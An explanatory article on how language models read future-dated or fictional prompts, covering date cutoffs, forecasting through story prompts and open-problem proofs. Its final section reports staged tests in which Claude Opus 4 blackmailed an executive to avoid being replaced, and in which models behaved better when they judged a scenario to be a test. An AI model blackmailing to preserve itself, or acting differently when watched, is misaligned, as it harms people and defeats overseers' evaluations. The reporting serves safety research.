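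They also found that models can be wrong about when their own training data end. When asked for its cutoff, gpt-oss-120B gave September 2021, but its accuracy dropped only after September 2023, and OpenAI's stated cutoff is in mid-2024. Grok-4 gave a date a full year before its developer's stated cutoff. Such a model can't reliably tell which dates are later than its training data, so it may treat a true report from last year the same way as a paper dated 2045.

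### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers have no real documents from 2045 to test a model on, but they can train a model with an earlier cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The researchers chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. Other models trained only on old text include Ranke-4B and Machina Mirabilis. Text written today comes from decades after talkie's cutoff, and anyone can check the model's guesses.

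The researchers first measured how surprising later history was to talkie. They took nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the New York Times feature "On This Day" and calculated the model's surprise at each one in bits per byte, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The rise agrees with the results from the 1913 model described earlier.

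The leveling off is harder to interpret. It could mean that prediction stops getting worse after a few decades, but surprise was still climbing in 1949, nineteen years past talkie's cutoff, so this would not help with a nineteen-year gap. The plateau may also just mark the point where the model has no specific knowledge left to use and relies on the general pattern of news items, in which people die, sign treaties and win elections.

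Some later text also got past the filter on talkie's training data, so the model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An old book may have a modern introduction, for example, or a library may have recorded the wrong year. These leaks probably make the events of the 1930s and 1940s look less surprising than they should. They also confirm that documents with wrong dates get into training data in noticeable numbers, at least in scanned collections.

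A model's surprise at a text can't show which of the four readings it has adopted, because the text can be improbable under all of them. The text talkie wrote about the future reveals more. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie imagined a 2026 in which Europe has a billion inhabitants, iron railroads cross the continent, and books are cheap. Steamships take ten days between London and New York, and "winter will be passed in Paris, and the summer in London".

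A well-informed writer in 1930 would hardly have offered a ten-day voyage as a marvel of 2026, because the German liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. Talkie was most likely imitating nineteenth-century predictions, which must be common in its training data. The question about a distant year seems to have led it to write like the people who wrote about distant years, with their knowledge and tastes. The Alzheimer's prompt could go wrong in the same way if the model gave an old-fashioned idea of the future, even without writing a story with characters.

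Talkie did better on a more specific question. When asked whether there would be a second world war, it said one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but it warned of trouble between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. The answer reads like that of a thoughtful commentator in 1930 who got the main question wrong. It is only one answer, though, and the leaked text about the war may have contributed to the warning.

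Both answers came from a version of talkie that Levine and colleagues had trained for conversation. They built most of the first training examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, to avoid teaching the model modern habits. But they used Anthropic's Claude models to rate its replies and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behavior in anachronistic ways.

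Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on old text could write Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years after the cutoff. For these models, a Python program is close to a real document from the future. The researchers gave each model several example programs and a new problem, and allowed 100 attempts. The models did far worse than ones trained on the modern web, but they solved some problems and slowly improved with size. In one problem, the models were given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

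All the correct solutions were this simple and took little more than copying a pattern. Still, they show that a model can continue a kind of text it has never seen if the prompt contains real examples. Someone writing a prompt in 2026 has no such examples. Anything they add to the Alzheimer's abstract comes from the present, so a model that follows the pattern will follow a present-day one.

A harder test would be whether such a model can come up with things that people invented after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues suggest trying this with Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopying. This would be very close to asking a model for a paper from 2045, except that the examiners would know the answer. A model of talkie's size would probably fail, judging by talkie's record on one-line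 programs.

### Stating a year and writing from it

A person who believed it was 2045 would say so when asked the year, and would also write about 2040 in the past tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested language models for both behaviors. They asked each model for the current year in ten different wordings. Separately, they repeated the verb count they had run on OLMo 2's training data, this time on the models. They took the year implied by a model's verbs to be the first for which the model prefers "is", "are" or "will" to "was" or "were" after a phrase like "In 2030 there".

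In 13 base models, the implied current year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. So by default a base model writes as if the present were about the time its training data end, and it will continue "In 2045 there" with something like "will be".

Base models are much vaguer about the current year when stating it. After pre-training, the smallest OLMo 2 model gave 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompt wordings. After its first round of assistant training, it always gave 2023, the most common year in that round's data. When the researchers added 200 to every number between 1000 and 9999 in those data, the model trained on the altered data gave the year as 2223.

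They then tried to change both years with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. The prompt stated the current year, and they tested every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of the small OLMo 2 model trained on such prompts repeated the stated year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its verbs implied that year in only 1.7 percent.

| Year in the system prompt | Year the model stated | Year its verbs implied |
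|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

A model that has just confirmed that it is 2058 will therefore tend to write about 2040 as if it were still in the future. This looks like GPT-3.5's trouble with "today", but here the effect has been measured. The model accepts the date as a fact to repeat but keeps writing present-day text, which fits the second reading better than the third. A model that states the right date may therefore not be writing from the standpoint of that date.

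The gap between the year a model states and the year its verbs imply is smaller in some larger models, though not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year it was given, and its verbs matched that year in 53 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for the 9-billion-parameter version and 26 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The measure is strict, because verbs that shift to 2044 when the prompt gives 2045 count as a failure. The system prompt is also only one short sentence. The researchers didn't test a long document with many references to the 2030s as past, which might shift the verbs more.

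Changing the training worked better than prompting when the target year was not too far ahead. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in the small model's assistant training so that the present became 2041, its verb tenses implied that the present was 2040. With a target of 2058 they implied 2050, but with 2223 they fell back to 2022. Since 2045 lies between the two targets that came out roughly right, a developer could perhaps get a model to write as if from 2045 without date tags in pre-training. The model would use verb tenses suited to 2045 but would know no more about medicine than before.

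The researchers also tried editing the model's weights directly. This could move the year implied by the model's verb tenses to within six years of any target, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. No method they tried reliably moved both years, and they suggest that a model stores the two differently. If so, there may be no single belief about the date for a prompt to change.

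### When the date comes from the clock

Users rarely tell an assistant the date, and developers often insert it for them. A chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, can write the date into the system prompt with each message. Meta's template for Llama 3.2 puts the date directly below a line that gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023. Practically every conversation with a model is a future-dated prompt, since people use it after its cutoff.

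In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) studied how the date given to a model affects its test results. They compared six assistant models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on four standard tests: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, grade-school math problems, programming tasks, and instructions with checkable requirements, such as avoiding commas. Each model answered 96 items from each test. The researchers always picked the most probable next token, and a rerun with the same date gave the same output, so any difference came from the date.

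When the date given to a model changed between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 percent of items flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flips largely cancelled out, so scores typically moved by only about 2 points. In one flip, a Llama model had to solve x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic where 2 counts as 0. Given the date 10 February 2025, it worked out that 1² + 1 is 2, decided that this wasn't 0, and answered incorrectly. Given 12 February, it answered correctly.

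Moving the date by a single day flipped a median of 4.3 percent of items, and changing how many questions the computer processed at once flipped 4.2 percent. A one-day change is unlikely to make a math question seem more fictional, so most of these flips reflect sensitivity to tiny changes of any kind. A few flipped answers after a change from 2026 to 2045 would therefore not show that the model reads the later date as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues' article that failed for 2050 and passed for 2100 could easily be a case of this sensitivity.

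The researchers then searched for the dates that most changed each model's output, in any year from 0 to 9999 and including impossible dates such as 31 February. They searched with one set of questions and measured the damage on another. These are some of the results:

| Model | Test | Date in the system prompt | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 17 January 3846 | −36.5 |
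| Llama-3.1-8B | Math problems | 1 May 1342 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instructions | 28 September 1963 | −20.8 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Math problems | 31 February 8870 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Multiple choice | 9 June 7325 | +2.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Multiple choice | 14 June 8136 | +3.1 |

Only the two Llama models had statistically significant losses. They mostly lost points by refusing to answer, sometimes with a remark about the date. One response read, "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". Llama-3.1-8B got 36 multiple-choice questions wrong only under that date, and 33 of those answers contained a refusal or questioned the date. When Llama-3.2-3B was asked for an essay without commas under a 1963 date, it objected that the date was invalid because it came before the birth of the computer, then wrote the essay. The model failed the task because its objection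 contained commas.

The smaller Llama seems to have kept its knowledge when given a 1941 date. Its score fell by 18.8 points when Zahran and colleagues graded what it wrote, but by only 5.2 points when they used the probability it gave to each answer letter.

The details of these refusals don't fit well with the idea that the models recognized an impossible date. Most refusals were generic, along the lines of "I can't help with that," and only 6 of 25 checked from the smaller model mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. The larger model lost 36.5 points on 17 January 3846 and none on 14 July 3846, but a model that objected to the year would have objected to both. The researchers also tried about 50 years from 1 to 9999 with the day fixed at 14 July, and this model never lost more than 5.2 points on the two tests in the table.

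The stated cutoff has some influence. For the smaller Llama, the damaging dates were all before December 2023, so the system prompt placed the present before the end of the model's training data. When the researchers changed the stated cutoff to 1900, the loss under the 1941 date disappeared. But changing it to 3000, which left the contradiction in place, also removed more than half of the loss. Of the damaging dates in the table, only 3846 is in the future, and the larger Llama did not have these problems with most other far-off years. So the study gives little reason to think that a future date in itself harms a model's performance.

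The other four models mostly ignored the date. With the date set to 20 December 1300, IBM's Granite explained generative adversarial networks, a machine learning technique from 2014, in bullet points. Told that it was April 1780, decades before anyone had described a dinosaur, a model from the French company Mistral wrote a comic article about the extinction of the dinosaurs. Both responses failed the test because of a missing keyword and an unclosed quotation mark, not because they ignored the date. They are clear examples of the second reading, in which the prompt is an ordinary request with an odd detail that the model can ignore.

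But the setup favors that reading. The tests ask for a letter, a number, a program or a short piece of writing, and offer little opportunity for a story. The date is also in the system prompt, outside the text the model works on, whereas "Published March 2045" is part of the abstract and gives information about its author. An assistant can ignore a wrong date in its system prompt more easily than one in the document it has to continue. All six models are also small by the standards of late 2026.

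The belief-training experiments by Sutradhar and Roger are closer to the second situation because the later date is part of the claim. One invented claim was that CERN, the European physics laboratory, had announced a new fundamental force in March 2026. The trained model did worst on claims like this one because it tended to name the prompt as its source, which fits the fourth reading. An assistant that handled the Alzheimer's abstract the same way would accept the trial for the sake of the conversation and keep attributing it to the user. It would not write a story or continue the paper as one of the investigators.

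## Whether a fictional frame keeps real knowledge out of the answer

Besides the views that models read strange prompts as fiction and that prompt writers can get models to take them seriously, there is a third possibility: a model may treat a prompt as a story and still use what it knows to write it. If a model continues the Alzheimer's abstract as a short story, the story may still contain real medical knowledge, because the model has learned from the same medical papers as one that answers a medical question. Similarly, a novelist who is also a neurologist will write a more accurate hospital scene than one who isn't.

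One way to test this is to choose something a model hasn't read but could guess from its training data, ask for it both directly and inside a story, and compare the answers.

### Oscar winners in a story

Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, made this comparison in the spring of 2023. The training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then ended in September 2021, so the researchers asked about events of 2022, including the Academy Awards that March. Their direct prompt listed the nominees for an award and asked which was most likely to win, given the buzz around them and patterns from previous years. Their story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony, the presenter reads out the same nominees, and the scene ends with the announcement of the winner. Two research assistants each entered every prompt 50 times.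 GPT-4 named the real winner this often:

| Award and winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Picture, *Coda* | 2% | 18% |

The story prompt's advantage is smaller than it looks, because GPT-4 often avoided the direct question. For Best Actor, it declined to choose in 48 answers and named several people in 26. Of the 26 answers that named one person, 19 (73 percent) named Will Smith and 7 named Denzel Washington. So 54 of the 78 points in the story prompt's lead came from getting the model to commit to a name. For Best Actress, 59 direct answers named one person, and 13 of them (22 percent) named Chastain, about what random guessing among five nominees would give. The stories named her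 42 percent of the time, so here the story prompt also improved the choice.

Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had made GPT-4 reluctant to predict because people might use its predictions for gambling or financial advice. GPT-4 also declined to suggest a cause when they described a headache and blood in the urine. But when they asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play about a patient with similar symptoms, the doctor in the scene ordered tests and mentioned a urinary infection, kidney stones, a kidney infection and cancer, which are all real causes of blood in the urine.

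The percentages in the table measure consistency more than accuracy. A hundred answers about one award amount to one prediction, and the percentage would be just as high if GPT-4 had usually picked a nominee who lost, as GPT-3.5 did for Best Supporting Actor and Best Actress. In GPT-3.5's stories, J. K. Simmons won the first award 83 times out of 100 and Olivia Colman won the second 69 times, but neither won in reality. Asked directly about Best Actress, GPT-3.5 had chosen Kristen Stewart 68 times, so the story prompt only replaced one frequent wrong answer with another. GPT-4's usual choice in the stories was correct for four of the five awards, which is a good result from a very small sample.

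The results might also have been in GPT-4's training data. To check this, Pham and Cunningham asked for winning lottery numbers, the final four teams and champion of the 2022 college basketball tournament, and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. Both models failed on all of these with both kinds of prompt, so a large leak of later text into the training data is unlikely. A small leak is harder to exclude, because the ceremony got heavy coverage after Will Smith struck the presenter Chris Rock on stage, and a few stray articles from 2022 would be much more likely to mention Smith's award than a lottery draw.

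The prompt for Best Supporting Actor may have contained a clue. It lists Kotsur first and the other nominees alphabetically after him, as a published list of results might, whereas the other four prompts list all their nominees alphabetically. GPT-4 chose Kotsur in every story. GPT-3.5 chose him only twice from the same list, so the clue can't have been very strong for that model.

The researchers repeated the experiment in May 2024, when GPT-4's training data ran to December 2023 and so included the results. For Best Picture, GPT-4 named *Coda* in all 100 stories but in only 2 of the 100 direct answers, so the nonfictional prompt seems to have kept real knowledge out of the answer. The type of document may explain this. Asking which film is most likely to win suggests an article written before the ceremony, which would name a favorite, while a scene in which the presenter announces the winner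 requires the actual result. The direct prompt had this effect for only one award. GPT-4 named the Best Actor correctly every time with both prompts, and the Best Actress 93 times when asked directly and 100 times in a story.

The same rerun gives a reason to distrust stated cutoffs. GPT-3.5's stated cutoff was now January 2022, two months before the ceremony, yet the model named Will Smith every time with both prompts. The four extra months of film coverage might explain this, or the model might have learned from some text written after the ceremony.

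Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly inflation and unemployment rates. Both models declined every direct request. When the prompt set up a story in which an unnamed economist lectures to undergraduates, the figures were mostly wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the true unemployment rate fell within GPT-4's range of answers in every month. The inflation answers matched much less well, and the true rate was an outlier among them in eight months. Even in an invented scene, a character's identity affects what text a model predicts, as a document's heading does. Adding the real news that Russia had invaded Ukraine made GPT-4's figures less accurate.

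In the 2024 rerun, Powell's unemployment figures matched the official ones in every story, but his inflation figures were still wrong, even though the correct ones were now in the training data. The researchers attribute this to there being several measures of inflation but only one usual measure of unemployment. If so, a model writing a story can reliably reproduce a fact that sources state in one form, but is less reliable when they give several versions.

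### Later tests of story prompts

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tried the same idea on far more questions. The main set had 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. Lu gave 12 models each question along with summaries of recent news articles. The direct prompt told the model it was an expert forecaster and asked it to work through the evidence before giving a probability. The story prompt asked for a film script of under 150 words, set the day after the outcome, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and state the probability their own models had given.

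Lu scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. These are six of the 12 models:

| Model | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
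| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Every model except Qwen3-235B did worse with the story prompt, and Qwen3-235B's gain was too small to be meaningful. On a second set of 130 questions, for which Lu collected the news before anyone knew the outcomes, 10 of the 12 models did worse with the story prompt.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4 had avoided many of Pham and Cunningham's direct questions, whereas Lu's direct prompt nearly always got a forecast, so there were few evasions for the story to get around. Lu's 150-word script also left little room to weigh evidence, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fiction from the effect of a short answer. However, o3 can reason before it writes the script, and its score still fell to about the level that the older GPT-4o reached when asked directly.

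Lu's story prompt also had to insist that the forecasters are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote a scene in which Silver and Tetlock had missed the outcome. The models may have done this because a mistaken forecast makes a better scene than a correct one. The story prompt also made both Claude Sonnet models very underconfident, so that events they put at about 50 percent happened about 80 percent of the time.

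In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared a plain prompt with 37 variations of it, using four models and 100 forecasting questions. None of the variations was a full story, but a few came close. A simulated dialogue made the Brier score worse by 0.009, an expert persona improved it by 0.001, and a premortem, which asks the forecaster to look back on an imagined outcome, improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only two prompts, one of which asked for Bayesian reasoning, had a clear effect in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse.

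A second study by the same researchers added two reasoning models and longer prompts. One prompt asked the model to imagine that a year had passed and the outcome "has definitely occurred", and then to imagine the opposite. That prompt didn't reliably help either. The models in both studies scored only a little better than 0.25 and had no news articles to work from, so there may have been little knowledge for any prompt to bring out.

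A fictional frame therefore doesn't seem to keep a model's knowledge out of its answer. It can help when the model would otherwise leave out a good guess, and it tends to hurt when a good answer takes careful reasoning. None of the models in these studies is newer than June 2025, though, and a newer one might reason well enough before answering that the frame matters less.

### When a text announces a solution

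The Oscar prompts list five or ten names that include the right answer, but a request for new research gives the model no such list. The two alignment prompts from Hubinger and colleagues, described earlier, were requests of this kind. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote an essay denying that there is a single solution. When "ARC Technical Report" and the heading "Introduction" were added, it wrote a text announcing one. Both were first attempts, with the model set to always choose its most probable next token.

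The two texts are more alike than their openings suggest. The essay recommends defining the system's goals and then developing a framework that includes ethical considerations, while the report promises a set of principles and strategies. Both call for a "comprehensive approach".

A heading like "ARC Technical Report" makes a model more likely to announce a solution, because such an announcement fits the heading whether or not the solution works. Suppose, for illustration, that a model announces a solution 2 percent of the time after a short title and 95 percent of the time after this longer heading, and that one in a thousand announcements is correct. The longer heading then raises the chance of a correct solution from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 1,000, but nearly all the additional announcements are wrong. If the model can't solve the problem at all, the heading adds only wrong announcements.

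The reluctant essay is a problem for a different reason. Hubinger and colleagues think GPT-3.5 predicted that a paper with that title would discuss what a solution might involve without giving one, which they agree a paper written today would probably do. They point out that if no living author could do a task at some level, a model that predicts present-day documents won't demonstrate that ability even if it has it.

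### Problems that everyone knows are unsolved

Assistant models show a similar reluctance with famous open problems. Goedecke argues in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* that models' beliefs about their own abilities often limit them. In Goedecke's experience, models told to prove a famous conjecture won't even try, and Anthropic's Mythos kept trying to give up on a hard problem. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* also reports, from mathematicians' accounts, that models try to avoid looking for a new proof by pointing to people's failed attempts.

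The training data make this reasonable. Nearly everything written about a famous open conjecture is a survey, a partial result or an unsuccessful attempt, so another text of that kind is the most likely continuation. It is often the honest answer, too. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026) describes a model that failed to prove an open conjecture but invented no theorems and didn't claim success, which the expert who reviewed its work found appropriate. The paper treats the failure as a sign of a fundamental limit of language models, but later results from the same year contradict this. The same caution is a drawback if the model could find a proof.

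OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture explicitly addresses this caution. The conjecture, which several mathematicians proposed in the 1970s, is about networks of points joined by lines called edges. It says that if no single edge is the only link between two parts of a network, some collection of loops runs along every edge exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because each edge belongs to two faces. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* notes that the same idea works for every network that one can draw on paper without crossing lines, so the difficulty was to prove the conjecture for all the others.

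OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* states the problem and continues, "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists." It allows web searches for ordinary background but not for finding out whether the conjecture is open, and adds, "do not answer that it is open". It also rules out proofs for special kinds of network, reductions to another unproved conjecture, computer checks up to a fixed size, and explanations of why the problem is difficult. These exclusions cover most of the kinds of text that people had written about the conjecture, which a model might otherwise produce.

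The remaining problem is telling complete proofs from texts that only look like complete proofs, as with the alignment report. Much of the rest of the prompt deals with this. OpenAI asked for adversarial agents, copies of the model that look for faults, to check every candidate proof for specific errors, such as covering an edge the wrong number of times or assuming something equivalent to the conjecture. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model ran 64 agents in parallel and found a proof in just under an hour, although the prompt had told it to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up.

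Unlike a prompt dated 2045, this prompt has no invented author, journal or date, and it openly asks the model to suppose that a proof exists. The model can therefore recognize the text as a prompt and still do what it asks. Recent models don't need a pretended author, partly because developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers regardless of the persona the model adopts.

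It is unclear how much the instruction to assume a proof exists contributed. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt is scaffolding to get the model to put in the necessary effort. The Decoder emphasizes the assumption, which rules out the model's most likely honest answer, that the conjecture is open. But OpenAI also used a strong model, many agents with different approaches, and strict checks. No published experiment appears to have tested a model on the same problems with and without the statement that a proof exists.

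The closest thing is a study of less famous problems. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took 200 random conjectures from recent mathematics papers and asked for a proof or a counterexample, a case in which the conjecture fails. Whatever one model left unresolved went to another, along with the earlier attempts:

| Model | Conjectures attempted | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed |
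|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed an answer for 41 percent of the conjectures when asked only for "a sustained attempt to prove or refute" each one, so models don't always need to be told that a solution exists. But these conjectures were only months old, so they lacked a fifty-year history of failed attempts.

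Some of the first answers were more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem, and the typical one involved 40 web searches. So the researchers removed web search for the later models and told them not to discuss the conjecture's status in the literature. The later models resolved more conjectures, but they were also stronger and had the earlier attempts to build on, so the study can't show what the new instructions contributed.

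The study also shows a risk in copying OpenAI's statement that an affirmative proof exists. If the conjecture is false, a model given that statement would look for a proof that doesn't exist. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of the 200 conjectures, though some only exploit careless wording in the conjecture, such as one that uses a network with a single point. A second run of the same model accepted 84 percent of all the proposed proofs and counterexamples, but Jenne and colleagues didn't have experts check them.

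### Recombining known facts and finding new results

The mathematician Thomas Bloom calls the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture short and elementary, and thinks somebody could have found it in the 1980s. The Decoder reports that Bloom traces its main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI's paper doesn't cite. The key step involves a small, counterintuitive twist. Bloom suspects that a person would have tried the obvious version first, seen it fail and moved on, whereas the model kept trying variations. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes another problem, which ChatGPT solved with a formula that was well known in related areas of mathematics but that nobody had thought to use on this one.

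So a result can be new even when it combines only known information. Finding a new result differs from simply recombining information in how hard it is to get the combination right. To name an Oscar winner in a scene, GPT-4 had to condense a lot of film coverage into one name, and any name on the list made a workable scene. A proof needs many steps that are all correct, and most combinations of known methods fail at some step. A story can include the known methods, for example by having a character mention the 1983 method, but the story works as long as the other characters accept the proof, even if it is wrong.

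Someone or something outside the text therefore has to check a new result. The research organization Epoch AI points out that an open problem has no complete solution in the literature for a model to reproduce, so there is no known answer to grade against. Existing benchmarks of open problems handle this by choosing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify.

Even experts can misjudge a proof. In February, OpenAI (2026) published its model's attempts at the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge. The company first believed the attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. The raw proof for the 60-year-old problem was also poor, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, and an expert had to sift through it to understand the model's approach.

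Developers increasingly build the checking into the system. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, describe a system in which several agents look for proofs and another verifies them. They ran it on about 3,800 open problems from research papers, without human guidance on individual problems, and it solved about 200. Without a verifier, some of the other 3,600 or so attempts would probably have ended in a convincing but wrong proof. OpenAI published ten other results with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. As Willison (2026) noted, OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it had tried without success, so even if all ten proofs are correct, they give little idea of how often the method works.

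A model can check some surprising results itself. minimaxir (2026) describes a case in which a researcher at Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for more than 80 years. Someone gave the counterexample to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which verified it in seven different ways. The news was at least as hard to believe as the headlines that Gemini 3 dismissed as fakes, but Claude could check it by calculation and didn't have to decide whether to trust the user.

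Medicine offers fewer checks of this kind. A model that reads the Alzheimer's abstract as fiction could still fill the story with real biology, and could even make a good guess at the treatment. A laboratory could test part of that guess now, such as whether a compound in the story binds to its supposed target protein, and a positive result would give researchers a lead. The memory scores of the 1,904 patients would still be invented, because only a trial could produce real ones.

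## Whether assistants behave differently when they think a scenario is invented

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers changed a prompt and inferred from the output how the model had read it. Researchers with access to a model's activations can change how the model reads a prompt without changing the prompt itself. They have mostly done this with assistant models working as agents, which read emails, run programs and make decisions on someone's behalf. The researchers place the model in an invented office drama and record what it does, such as whether it deletes a file it should keep.

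Developers test models in staged situations before release, so they have a practical reason to study whether models behave differently when they think a scenario is invented. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested, whether it states this in its output or the recognition is present only in its activations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results make it look safer than it is.

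### Runs that called the scenario real

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known staged scenario. The model plays an AI that manages email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive plans to replace it that day and is having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario to rule out milder options, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86 of 100 runs. When its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, it did so in 96.

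Anthropic then added a notice to the prompt telling the model to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before proceeding. Over 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 wrote that it was in an evaluation 64.8 percent of the time and that the situation was real 21.4 percent of the time, and didn't commit to either in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5 percent of the runs it called an evaluation and 55.1 percent of the runs it called real.

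The gap is large, but the runs were grouped by whether the model called the situation real, not assigned at random. The model might have called it real because that fitted the blackmail it was already heading towards, or something else might have made it both suspicious and careful in some runs. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

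The notice seems to have had a larger effect than the model's conclusion about whether the scenario was real. The percentages work out to 59 cases of blackmail in the "real" runs and 21 in the "evaluation" runs. Even if all 69 undecided runs had ended in blackmail, the total would be 149 of 500, or 30 percent, far below the rates without the notice. Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a situation is real unless a prompt raises the question. Thinking about tests may also remind a model of the rules it learned in training.

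### Features that respond to staged situations

To find out whether a model behaves differently because it thinks a scenario is invented, researchers have to change what it thinks about the scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to do this. In scenarios built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model remarked on being tested 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. Training had apparently made it more likely to mention that it might be in a test, but no better at recognizing one.

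Anthropic looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. Anthropic compared an early version of the model, partway through its assistant training, with the final one. Several of the features that had grown most on staged scenarios concerned fakery:

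- **Fake or suspicious content** responds to false statements and made-up terms, and promotes words like "fraud".
- **Fictional content and entities** promotes the word "fictional".
- **Machine-generated text** responds to boilerplate and nonsense, and promotes "lorem", the first word of a standard placeholder text.
- **Rationalism and AI safety** responds to LessWrong and to discussions of AI risk.

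All four features were active on the emails in the blackmail scenario. The last one probably reflects the type of document, since a story about an AI that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced resembles what people worried about AI write. On ordinary documents of the kind used in pre-training, the features hardly changed between the two versions. The growth therefore seems specific to staged scenarios, and Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios very similar to one of its test sets.

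Anthropic then suppressed these features by steering, which here means subtracting a direction at every token instead of adding one:

h′ = h − c·v

As before, h is the list of activations, v is the direction, and c sets the strength. The researchers tuned c by trial and error, because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the model write gibberish. They tried 14 directions, some of which came from pairs of sentences, as the plausibility directions did. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

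### What suppression changed

The main test was a set of 100 staged temptations, in which the model had a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence before an audit. Anthropic also tried two smaller sets:

| Scenarios | Runs with remarks about a test, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
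| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the staged temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced the remarks about testing, but suppressing only some of them led to harmful actions. When Anthropic suppressed ten random features equally strongly as a control, the remarks fell less and no harmful actions occurred, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. Even in the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions slightly less often than the roughly 11 percent rate of Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

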